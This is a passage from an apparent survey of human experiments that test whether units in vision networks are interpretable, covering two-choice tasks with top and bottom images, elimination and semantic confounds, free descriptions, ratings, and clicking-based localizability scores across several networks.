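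The captions failed when the images shared a material or a shape. A group that seemed to be about felt was captioned "tennis ball", and one about black circles was captioned "cup of coffee". Captioning programs have improved greatly since 2020, but a program that describes one image well may not find what many images have in common. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) introduced a method for describing whole sets of images and compared it with single-image captioning models. Two of these, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, both from 2023, gave their best captions overall when they saw one image picked at random from the set. One image may be enough for a set of photos of the same kind of object, but not for paintings that share only a style, because a style becomes clear from looking at many of them.

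### Groups without a name

Should a group count as meaningful if no one can say what it is? A name is useful because it lets a researcher report what a unit responds to and lets others look for exceptions. If people learn a group from examples but can't name it, the experimenter knows they have learned something but not what it is.

Still, people can learn categories that they struggle to name. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, taught people to sort three-coloured discs into two categories, where one colour on each disc always indicated its category. Some participants saw colours that were easy to name, such as blue and orange, and others saw shades that English speakers rarely name the same way, such as a greyish pink that some called "light dusty rose". Accuracy during learning was 84.0% with the nameable colours and 67.7% with the others, although people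 could tell the shades within each set apart equally fast. In a replication with different key colours, the accuracies were 82.7% and 75.0%. Names clearly help, probably because "it's the blue ones" is an easy hypothesis to form and remember. But of the 50 people who had the hard-to-name colours across the two experiments, 34 were answering at least three quarters of the trials correctly by the end.

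If a group had to be nameable to count as meaningful, whether it was meaningful would depend on the vocabulary of the people looking at it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect machines to have concepts that human languages lack, and propose coining new words for them. Under their proposal, a group that people can learn from examples but can't describe is a candidate for a new word. Coining one requires some evidence that there is something to name, and measuring the group's coherence with random distractors is a reasonable first check.

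Some visual features that affect neurons may be hard to describe in words. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe which images excite or suppress individual neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. To test each description, they used a program to generate new images from it, then fed the images to a model that predicts the neuron's response. Descriptions of what excites a neuron worked for over 96% of neurons in both V1, an early visual area, and V4, a later one. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of neurons in V4 but only 56% in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may lack the means to express such low-level features. No human observers took part, so it is unknown whether people could learn these features from examples.

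A description can also fail because its writer missed the relevant feature. In a second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours and shapes from the teachers, who could see only which objects were valuable and where they were. Their messages became much less effective, but their demonstrations worked as well as before. This fits the conclusion of *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) that demonstration holds up better than explanation when teacher and learner perceive things differently. Examples are therefore safer when no one is sure what a unit responds to. A low describability score counts against a group only if people can't learn it from examples either.

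People who can name a group may still not know its limits. In a small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants described two directions found by a sparse autoencoder, then predicted on a scale from 0 to 2 how strongly each would activate on parts of new images. Most correctly identified the themes as "branches" and "water", but the average correlation between their predictions and the real activations was only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Only 7 of 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of the six images on which the direction did not activate at all, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest.

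## Choosing which of two images activates a unit more strongly

Laina and colleagues' groups had a fixed boundary, but a neuron's top images are only the highest in a long ranking by activation strength. An experimenter can therefore show people some examples, ask which of two new images activates the neuron more strongly, and check their answer against the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced this task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later studies of single neurons have mostly built on it.

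### Two panels and two new photos

Borowski and colleagues tested channels of InceptionV1 and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photos by how strongly they activated each channel. A participant saw nine images from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other. Two query images, one from each end of the ranking, appeared in between, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. Participants answered by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also recorded their confidence. They had unlimited time and learned the right answer after each trial. Those who knew nothing about neural networks were told only that a computer program had "favorite images".

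Laina and colleagues' task had no panel of weakly activating images. The contents of such a panel depend on where in the network the experimenter reads the activations. Borowski and colleagues read them before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so the lowest-ranked images are the ones that push the unit furthest below zero, and they can share a theme of their own. In the units that participants found easy, the strongly and weakly activating panels seemed to contrast dogs with people, food with cats, or round shapes with angular ones. Participants in such a trial are sorting two photos between two groups, and they can answer correctly by understanding either group.

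The query images also had extreme activations. The strongly activating one ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was among the lowest 20. Borowski and colleagues chose these images to measure how well people could do under the best conditions. They warn that the results may not apply to queries with less extreme activations.

### Photos against synthetic images

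The study's main aim was to test feature visualization, a popular way of showing what a unit responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, with constraints that keep the result from looking like noise. In principle, the synthetic image should contain only what activates the unit, whereas photos never show a pattern in isolation. For example, the top photos for a unit that responds to feathers will mostly be of birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and sky.

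In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks answered questions about 45 units. Some trials had photos as reference images, some had synthetic images, and some had none. The queries were always photos. Participants were right 92% of the time with reference photos (±2 points, two standard errors) and 82% with synthetic images (±4). They were also more confident with reference photos, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

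Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%, so people evidently couldn't reliably identify the answer from the two queries alone, for instance by picking the more cluttered one. This condition removes both reference panels at once, so it doesn't show which panel people learn from.

The second experiment covered 80 units and had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no background in the subject. When participants saw the full panels of strongly and weakly activating images, accuracy was 91% for photos and 72% for synthetic images. Laypeople did about as well as experts. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy dropped to 73% for photos and 64% for synthetic images. Adding more images or the weakly activating ones raised it, particularly for photos. Hand-picking units that look easy to interpret made little difference in the first experiment, so published examples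 of feature visualizations are probably not much clearer than the rest.

Photos may have an unfair advantage as reference images when the queries are photos too. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use natural images because people want to know how a unit behaves on them. That is a reasonable argument if the goal is prediction, but the comparison is a less clear measure of whether people have found the right pattern. If a unit responds to feathers, someone who looks at nine photos of birds and concludes "birds" will usually pick the right query, since a new photo full of feathers most likely shows a bird. Synthetic images help less in this way. Part of the photos' lead of 10 to 19 points may therefore come from things that merely accompany the pattern.

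The synthetic images were also very different from the network's usual inputs, and their activations were about ten times those of the top photos. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the image generation early, once the activations matched those of the photos, but the resulting images hardly showed anything meaningful.

People learn more about a unit from the photos that activate it most strongly than from synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues were less sure what people learn from these photos. When they looked through the trials afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

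### Nine networks and 767 units

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, dates from 2014, and vision networks have since become much larger and more accurate. Researchers had two reasons to hope that units in the newer networks would also be easier to understand. A larger network has more neurons, so it might not need to use one neuron for several patterns. And networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same visual features.

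*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some pairs differed mainly in one respect. For example, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B each had a version trained on about a million ImageNet photos and a CLIP version trained on 400 million captioned images. Another version of ResNet-50 was trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

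Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units, about 84 from each network. They picked each unit by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units would not dominate. Each unit had ten different trials, and three online workers answered each trial, giving 30 answers per unit. Each worker did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials with five obvious ones mixed in to check attention.

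The study collected 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. The checks excluded people who missed two or more of the obvious trials, finished implausibly fast or slowly, or nearly always clicked in the same position. They also excluded repeat participants, and 10,570 responses were rejected for that reason alone.

With photos as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it on about 60% of the questions. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse with the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than with GoogLeNet. How well people understood a network's units was unrelated to its accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, and to a measure of how human-like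 its decisions were. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photos for all seven networks tested with them. They helped most with the specially trained network, but even for that network people did far better with photos.

Units within one network differed much more than the networks' averages did, and Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that might explain this. A unit's depth mattered only in the two CLIP networks, where people understood later layers better (correlations of 0.39 and 0.64). They also tested whether units were easier if their activation was concentrated in one part of the image or if they were active in few images, but neither property made a noticeable difference.

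Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units so that they could reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, which they considered the smallest difference of practical importance. They would very likely have detected a gain of that size from scale, but could have missed one of three or four points. They also tested only single neurons. If larger networks spread their patterns over more neurons at once, this test would miss any improvement in the patterns themselves.

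### Queries from further down the ranking

All these scores come from queries at the extreme ends of the ranking. To test how much the scores depend on this, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme queries. They took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one from the matching percentile at the low end. They kept the same reference images.

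Their images came from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million photos, so the percentiles translate into ranks as follows.

| Version of the task | Percentile of the strong query | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 99.98 | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99 | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95 | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85 | 192,000 |

The reference images came from ranks 1 to 180.

Accuracy fell steeply from the easy to the medium version and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic reference images, ResNet-50's score dropped almost to 50%. Nearly all units became harder. How much a unit's score fell had little to do with how high it had been, so the units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the best understood in the harder ones. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at all levels, but the decline was just as clear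 for those 63.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of what a unit does overall is quite limited. Someone who studies the top nine images sees only a tiny part of the unit's ranking of images. The 180 images considered as reference images make up 0.014% of the collection. Later layers also receive the unit's moderate activations, which occur for far more images, and a name based on the top images may not apply to them.

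The harder versions favour units with common patterns over units with rare ones, whatever their coherence, so the fall doesn't prove that the units are incoherent. Consider an imaginary unit that responds only to zebras. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photos of zebras, so at the 99th percentile, which is rank 12,800, almost certainly neither query shows one. The difference in activation between the queries then has nothing to do with zebras, and people who understand the unit perfectly will score 50%. They would score much higher on a unit that responds to grass, because grass appears in a large share of photos.

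A second possibility is that the unit responds to different things at different strengths. Its strongest activations might come from cat faces and its moderate ones from car fronts. The reference images would then show only cats, and would not help people decide whether a car or a kitchen activates the unit more. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this. If a unit had separate kinds of behaviour, they would expect separate peaks in the distribution of its activations, but they found a single peak that tapers off smoothly.

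This argument has three weaknesses. The distributions shown are for 15 units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the difficulty test. A smooth distribution can also hide a change in what the images show, because two groups of images with overlapping activations can easily form one smooth slope. Finally, the activation is an average over the whole image, so a medium value can come from a small but perfect example of the pattern or from a faint response everywhere.

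Experimenters could separate these explanations by also taking reference images from further down the ranking. If people then learned to predict the moderate activations, the unit would have a recognisable pattern there that the top images alone had failed to convey. If they still did no better than chance, the moderate activations would probably not follow anything that people can see. The top images are a good guide to the rest for the curve detectors of Olah and colleagues, which still responded to curves at moderate activations. Without such a check, a high score in the easy version supports a claim about the top images only.

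### When the panels show different kinds of object

Even with extreme queries, a correct answer doesn't prove that the participant has noticed the pattern. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. Its top images will all show fish, and its lowest-ranked images might all show dogs. If the queries are a salmon and a poodle, participants can sort them correctly by telling fish from dogs, without noticing the scales.

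Colin and colleagues called this a semantic confound in their 2024 study and tried to remove it. They first ran the task much as Zimmermann and colleagues had, on neurons of ResNet-50, and participants were right 78.8% of the time (±1.5). They then repeated it with different weakly activating images. For each set of strongly activating reference images, they took the ImageNet labels and searched the 400 lowest-ranked photos for nine with the same labels. When there were too few, they widened the search using WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, so that "golden retriever" can be widened to "hunting dog" and then to "dog". After at most four rounds, they had matching images for all units but one, which they left out.

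Ideally, both panels show the same kinds of object and differ only in the pattern. For the unit that responds to scales, the second panel might show fish photographed from too far away for the scales to be visible.

With the matched images, accuracy on neurons was 76.2% (±1.6). This is 2.6 points lower than before, with a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points, so the confound seems to have inflated the earlier score slightly. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged the control only a partial success, so the confound's true effect may be larger.

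This is probably because the matching images must come from the 400 photos that activate the unit least. If a unit responds strongly to nearly every fish, those 400 will include hardly any fish, and the search has to move up to a category as broad as "animal". The panels may then show fish and dogs again, which now count as matched. The control therefore works worst where it is most needed, for units that respond to one kind of object.

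Answering by kind of object is also not always wrong, since some units may respond to fish as such. If the panels were perfectly matched for kind of object, such a unit would be impossible to test. But the ordinary task can't distinguish a unit that responds to fish from one that responds to scales. An experimenter would need queries that separate the two, such as a fish without visible scales and a lizard with them.

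### Ruling out the wrong image

In one trial from the 2024 study, the weakly activating panel shows monkeys, while the images in the strongly activating panel have no obvious common feature. People can still answer correctly by seeing that the unit does not respond to monkeys, rejecting the query image that fits that panel and choosing the other one. Unlike sorting fish from dogs, this doesn't require the strongly activating images to share anything.

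Participants had already described this strategy to Borowski and colleagues in interviews, saying that the choice was trivial if they could easily identify the weakly activating query. Those comments led the researchers to vary the panels in their second experiment, where adding the weakly activating images improved accuracy. The improvement alone doesn't show that people were ruling out the wrong image, since a contrast can also help them notice the right pattern.

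A formula makes the role of the second panel explicit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, model the choice by comparing each query with both panels. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the similarity of a query *q* to a panel *E*, and let + and − stand for strongly and weakly activating. After rearranging, the evidence for the correct answer is

[*s*(*q*₊, *E*₊) − *s*(*q*₋, *E*₊)] + [*s*(*q*₋, *E*₋) − *s*(*q*₊, *E*₋)].

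The first bracket measures how much better the correct query fits the strongly activating panel, and the second measures how much better the wrong query fits the weakly activating one. Even if the first is zero, the second can be large enough to determine the choice.

In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how well people do when only the weakly activating images can guide them. They took trials for two of the networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These contain little or no information about the unit's pattern. The weakly activating panel and the task stayed the same. If the task measured only whether people recognise the pattern, accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

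The score was 60.0% for ResNet-50 across 2,480 trials with 62 participants (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0), and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 across 1,840 trials with 46 participants (51.3 to 55.9). Both results are above chance, but the difference between them is a bigger problem than their size. If elimination raised all scores equally, it wouldn't affect comparisons, but here it helps more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

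### Does subtracting the baseline make the scores comparable?

In the 2023 study, participants scored about 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 appeared to have the more understandable units. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines:

- ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23 points
- ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points, which they give as 27

The order is now reversed. They use this to argue that raw accuracy is not comparable across networks.

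Whether the reversal is real depends on the assumption behind the subtraction. If we again assume that people either know the answer or guess, they know it on 66% of the ResNet-50 questions (66% + 34%/2 = 83%) and 60% of the ViT-B/32 questions. By the same reasoning, elimination alone gives them the answer on 20% of the questions for ResNet-50 and 7.2% for ViT-B/32. The share of questions on which they recognise the pattern is unknown, and it depends on how often recognition and elimination would both give them the answer.

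| Elimination works on | Pattern recognised, ResNet-50 | Pattern recognised, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| only questions where people also recognise the pattern | 66% | 60% |
| questions unrelated to where they recognise it | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| only questions where they don't recognise it | 46% | 52.8% |

In the first row, elimination works only on questions where people also recognise the pattern, so no correction is needed and ResNet-50 stays ahead. In the second row, elimination and recognition are assumed to be independent. For ResNet-50, people fail to eliminate on 80% of questions and fail at both on 34%, so they must miss the pattern on 34/80 = 42.5% and recognise it on 57.5%. The two networks are then almost level.

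The third row is simple subtraction with every figure doubled (2 × 23 = 46 and 2 × 26.4 = 52.8). ViT-B/32 leads only in this row, which requires that people never recognise the pattern on a question they could also have solved by elimination. That seems unlikely, because in the easy units that Borowski and colleagues describe, such as dogs against people, both panels were clear at once. If this is common, the true figures lie between the first two rows, and the ranking doesn't reverse.

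The numbers are also too uncertain to be strong evidence. After subtraction, the networks differ by 3.4 points. The two baselines give that difference a margin of error of about 3 points. Including the margin of about 2 points on ResNet-50's original score raises it to 3.6, without counting the uncertainty in the score for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues ran the ordinary task on ResNet-50 neurons in 2024, with slightly different units, they got 78.8%, compared with about 83% in the earlier study. Using their figure instead would change the result by more than the gap between the networks.

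The control may also mismeasure how much elimination contributes to the ordinary task. Participants who see no pattern in the strongly activating panel may study the other panel more closely than usual, which would make the baseline too high. But nine unrelated photos sometimes seem to share something by accident, and participants who rely on that apparent pattern may choose the wrong query, which would make the baseline too low.

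Subtraction is therefore hard to justify as a correction, and the claim that ViT-B/32 is the more understandable network is unsupported. The broader criticism is still valid, because the baselines of the two networks differ by 6.4 points, more than twice the gap between their original scores, and the baselines of the other seven are unknown. People may recognise the patterns moderately better in larger networks, or in smaller ones, even though all nine networks score about 80%.

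A better correction would compare the two versions of the task unit by unit. With enough answers for each unit, an experimenter could see whether elimination works mainly on units that people understand anyway, and therefore which row of the table is closest to the truth. The two published baselines can't show this because they are averages over many units. Colin and colleagues instead dropped the second query image. In their 2026 clicking and describing tasks, participants saw only strongly activating images, so they had no wrong image to rule out.

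## Naming a group and pointing to what its images share

Without a second query image, participants must produce their own answer. They can describe what the images share, click on it in a new image, or just rate whether the images share anything. Descriptions and clicks reveal more of what a person has understood than a choice between two images does, but they are harder to score. The experimenter needs a standard to compare them with, and any fault in that standard affects the score.

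### Free descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected 60,000 human descriptions of network units to train a program to write similar ones. They showed online workers the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked for one sentence summarising those regions. They told the workers that the regions might show several different things. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. Each description took about 30 seconds and cost $0.08.

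Free descriptions can reveal a polysemantic unit that a forced-choice test would miss, and no one has to suspect in advance that the unit has more than one theme. For one unit with two themes, the three workers wrote "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes".

Agreement between people is hard to judge. Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average score between workers was only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. For one unit, workers wrote "brown snakes", "long, thin objects" and "chains, poles and animals", which are different ideas of what the unit responds to. For another, they wrote "objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other", which express the same idea in different words.

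Descriptions also depend on which images people see. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), 12 people gave up to five labels to each learned direction after seeing five rows of six images. The first row held the images with the highest activations, and the others came from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles from the top. The lower rows let people notice if a theme fades or changes at moderate activations.

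### Same word, different idea

People often use different words for the same thing. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 20%. Labels for image groups can differ in the same way. One participant in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) rejected the label "curvy" for a group and proposed "sinusoidal". That counts as disagreement, though both words could describe the same wavy lines.

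The opposite problem, in which people use the same word but mean different things by it, is harder to notice. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but they differed systematically from one another. The researchers estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. People also overestimated how many others would agree with them.

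Suppose two participants both write "wheels" for a group of car wheels. The first means round things and the second means parts of cars. Their labels match, but in a new photo of a car door beside a clock, the first would expect the unit to respond to the clock and the second to the door. Asking them to point to the part they expect the unit to respond to would reveal the difference.

Another option is to compare how people sort images and ignore the names they choose. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave five people highlighted regions from photos of 12 bird species. Each person sorted the regions into groups and named them, and the researchers measured how much the groups overlapped. By this measure, two people who put the same regions together agree fully, even if one writes "beak" and the other writes "bill". The researchers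 report significant agreement between the five. The method takes more work, since each species had between 73 and 170 regions to sort. Two people can also still form the same group for different reasons.

### Ratings

Ratings are easier to collect because people only have to judge what they are shown. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) showed participants a unit's top images and a name that a program had assigned to the unit. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a concept, and then whether the name described it. Asking both questions makes it possible to tell a coherent group with a bad name from an incoherent group.

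Vague names are a problem here too, since "animal" fits every top image of a unit that responds to zebras. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how well a unit's activation correlates with the presence of the named concept across the whole image collection. "Animal" then scores badly, because most animals don't activate the unit.

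This stricter test is sensitive to careless answers. When Oikarinen and colleagues asked workers whether images contained clear concepts such as lizards, about 13% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, a worker checking 1,000 images for a concept that occurs in only one will probably find it but will also wrongly report the concept in about 130 others. Experimenters can reduce the problem by combining several people's answers and accounting for how rare the concept is.

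In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) used a method that starts from one photo and finds several groups of images, each sharing a different concept with it. For a picture of an astronaut, one group might show astronauts and another sunsets. They asked 32 people to rate several qualities of 21 groups, found from seven starting photos.

Before seeing the starting photo, participants judged the group's consistency, meaning how far its images shared a concept, and described the concept in one to four words. They recognised a common concept in 95% of cases. There is no comparable figure for random sets of images, so it is unclear how many of these answers came from participants judging generously.

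The next question, about relevance, did have controls. Participants saw a photo and said whether it contained the concept they had just described. For the real starting photo, 62% said it did fully and 17% said partially, 79% in all. The total was 33% for a random photo and 41% when the comparison relied on matching objects. Some of the answers for random photos may be correct, since a concept like "outdoors" fits many photos, but the 33% baseline shows how much a rating can overstate success.

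Nizan and colleagues also asked about diversity, to guard against groups of near-identical images. Participants compared each group with the results of an ordinary image search, and the new method did 14% better. They also judged whether the groups found for one photo differed from each other. The reported success rate is 90%, but only 67% found all three groups different, while the other 23% thought two were alike.

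### Clicking where a unit responds

Colin and colleagues combined describing with clicking in their 2026 study of six vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which serve as a general basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. The units were directions that sparse autoencoders found in each network's final representation.

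The researchers used the same 559 photos for every network so that the units tested would be comparable. Each photo came from a different broad ImageNet category. For each photo, they took the three units that mattered most to the network's classification, leaving out units active in more than 10% of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per network. The number of different units ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B, because one unit can be important for several photos. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

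In every trial, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates the unit, nine of the photos that activate it most, and a heatmap for each photo showing where the unit responds. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In the clicking task, participants then saw a new photo and clicked where they expected the unit to respond. The correct answer came from the new photo's own heatmap, which they couldn't see.

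The resulting score, called localizability, takes four steps to calculate:

1. Blur the heatmap slightly and read its value *v* at the clicked point.
2. Find *p*, the share of pixels with a value of *v* or less.
3. Find *p*_μ, the share of pixels with a value no higher than the heatmap's average.
4. Convert *p* to a score *s* between 0 and 1:

s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (p_μ − p) / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise.

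As an invented example, a heatmap has ten squares with the values 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45, 0.90 and 1.00. Seven of the squares are below the average of 0.30, so *p*_μ = 0.7. A click on the square with 0.90 has *p* = 0.9 and scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.83. A click on the square with 0.10 has *p* = 0.5 and scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.36.

A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance. In the first version of the paper, they also wrote that random clicks would score 0.5 on average, but they later dropped this claim. With many pixels, random clicks that land below the average activation have a mean score of 0.25, and the rest have a mean score of 0.75. If *p*_μ is the fraction of pixels below the average, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ, which equals 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the average. When a unit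 responds in one small spot, most pixels are below the average, so random clicks score less than 0.5 on average. At *p*_μ = 0.8, the expected score is 0.35.

Many people who don't understand a unit will click on the main object in the photo rather than at random, and this may often be a good guess. A control group that clicks without seeing the unit's images would show how often the guess is right, and whether it is right more often for some networks than for others.

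### Scoring the descriptions

For the describing task, Colin and colleagues chose about 300 units per network, spread evenly from the lowest to the highest localizability. They collected about three descriptions of each unit and scored them in two ways.

*Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the images. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, which can be compared by cosine similarity (1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular). The researchers cut a small square out of each of the nine top photos, centred on the point where the unit responds most strongly. A description's plausibility is its average similarity to the nine squares. With whole photos, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" got the same score, but with the squares the more specific description scored higher, 0.29 against 0.26. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and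 descriptions paired with images from a different unit averaged 0.19.

*Agreement* measures how similar people's descriptions of the same unit are. A separate language model, MPNet, turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs of descriptions. Three descriptions with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 get a score of 0.5, the same as three descriptions with pairwise similarities of 0.5, even though in the first case two people nearly agree and the third has a different idea.

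### Results for the six networks

The table gives the median for each network, except for confidence, which is an average. The second column comes from a check that scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

| Network | Localizability | Localizability with HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
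| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models, which are of similar size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The smaller ViT-S also does better in the descriptions, but it leads CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point in the clicking task. The differences in plausibility are small. SigLIP's score is still three quarters as far above the chance level of 0.19 as the best score.

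DINOv2 drew the highest confidence but had the lowest localizability and agreement, and the second-lowest plausibility. Confidence was a poor guide to plausibility and agreement, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.30, although ViT-B came second in confidence and did very well. Low confidence and low agreement suggest that a unit is ambiguous, while high confidence and low plausibility suggest that people have misread it, perhaps because its top photos show an obvious object that isn't what the unit responds to.

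### Heatmaps and CLIP as judges

RISE only estimates where a unit responds. When Colin and colleagues treated the highest point of each HSIC heatmap as a click and scored it with RISE, the medians were 89 to 95, so the two methods mostly agree on the location. But when the clicks are scored with HSIC instead, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls from second place to fourth. DINOv2 and SigLIP still score lowest. The clicks are therefore good evidence that units in DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to locate than those in ViT-B, but weak evidence of a general gap between supervised networks and foundation models.

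Some units may also have a clear meaning that isn't tied to one part of the image. People could easily understand a unit that responds to blurry photos, for example, but no place in a blurry photo is the right one to click, so descriptions are a fairer test of such units than clicks.

In the plausibility score, CLIP is both the judge and one of the networks under test. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with text. The two supervised networks still scored highest and SigLIP lowest with every judge, including SigLIP itself. The order in between is less certain, since CLIP drops from third place to fifth when a model called BLIP is the judge. All seven judges could still share a bias, for instance towards descriptions that name a common object. That might favour supervised networks, which learn from labels, especially as the study selected units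 by their importance for predicting ImageNet labels.

### Six networks, 33 correlations

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that might explain why some networks have more understandable units. The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a unit's response concentrates on a few pixels. They measured it on the heatmaps with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where *n* is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1. The order of the pixels makes no difference, so two active pixels count the same whether they are neighbours or in opposite corners.

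Locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This may be because people find it easier to understand a unit that responds to one small part of a photo. However, the same kind of heatmap was used to measure locality, give participants hints and score their clicks. If RISE works less well on some networks, its heatmaps for them could be more diffuse and less helpful, which would produce a similar correlation.

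The study also covered only six networks. It compared eleven properties with three scores, and seven of the 33 correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce one or two. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to pass, so a real link could easily be missed. This matters for the claim that there is no trade-off between understandable units and performance. All six correlations with image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into its parts) were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None passed the threshold, but a trade-off remains possible.

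A second property that seemed to matter was how well a network's similarity measurements match people's judgments for broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Its reported correlation with localizability is 0.84. Colin, Oliver and Serre list the underlying scores in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, and these give 0.84 as an ordinary correlation. The main paper calls it a rank correlation, but that would be only 0.77 and would not pass the threshold.

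Changing one network is a better test than comparing six that differ in many ways. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) ran the clicking task on a version of DINOv2 that had been trained further on people's judgements of fine visual similarity. This version scored 86.8, compared with 71.2 for the original and 78.1 for DINOv3. Across the six networks, matching people's fine similarity judgements had shown no positive link with localizability, but the networks differed by only about four points on that measure, too little to reveal much. The extra training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%. The researchers also noticed that the units responded to smaller areas and looked less visually rich. This fits the link between locality and localizability, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of locality from that of similarity.

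## Observers, sample sizes and scores

An intruder score of 70% and a two-choice score of 85% can't be compared as they stand, because guessing alone gives 20% with five images and 50% with two. The usual remedy is to correct for guessing. If *p* is the accuracy and *c* the chance level, the corrected score is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

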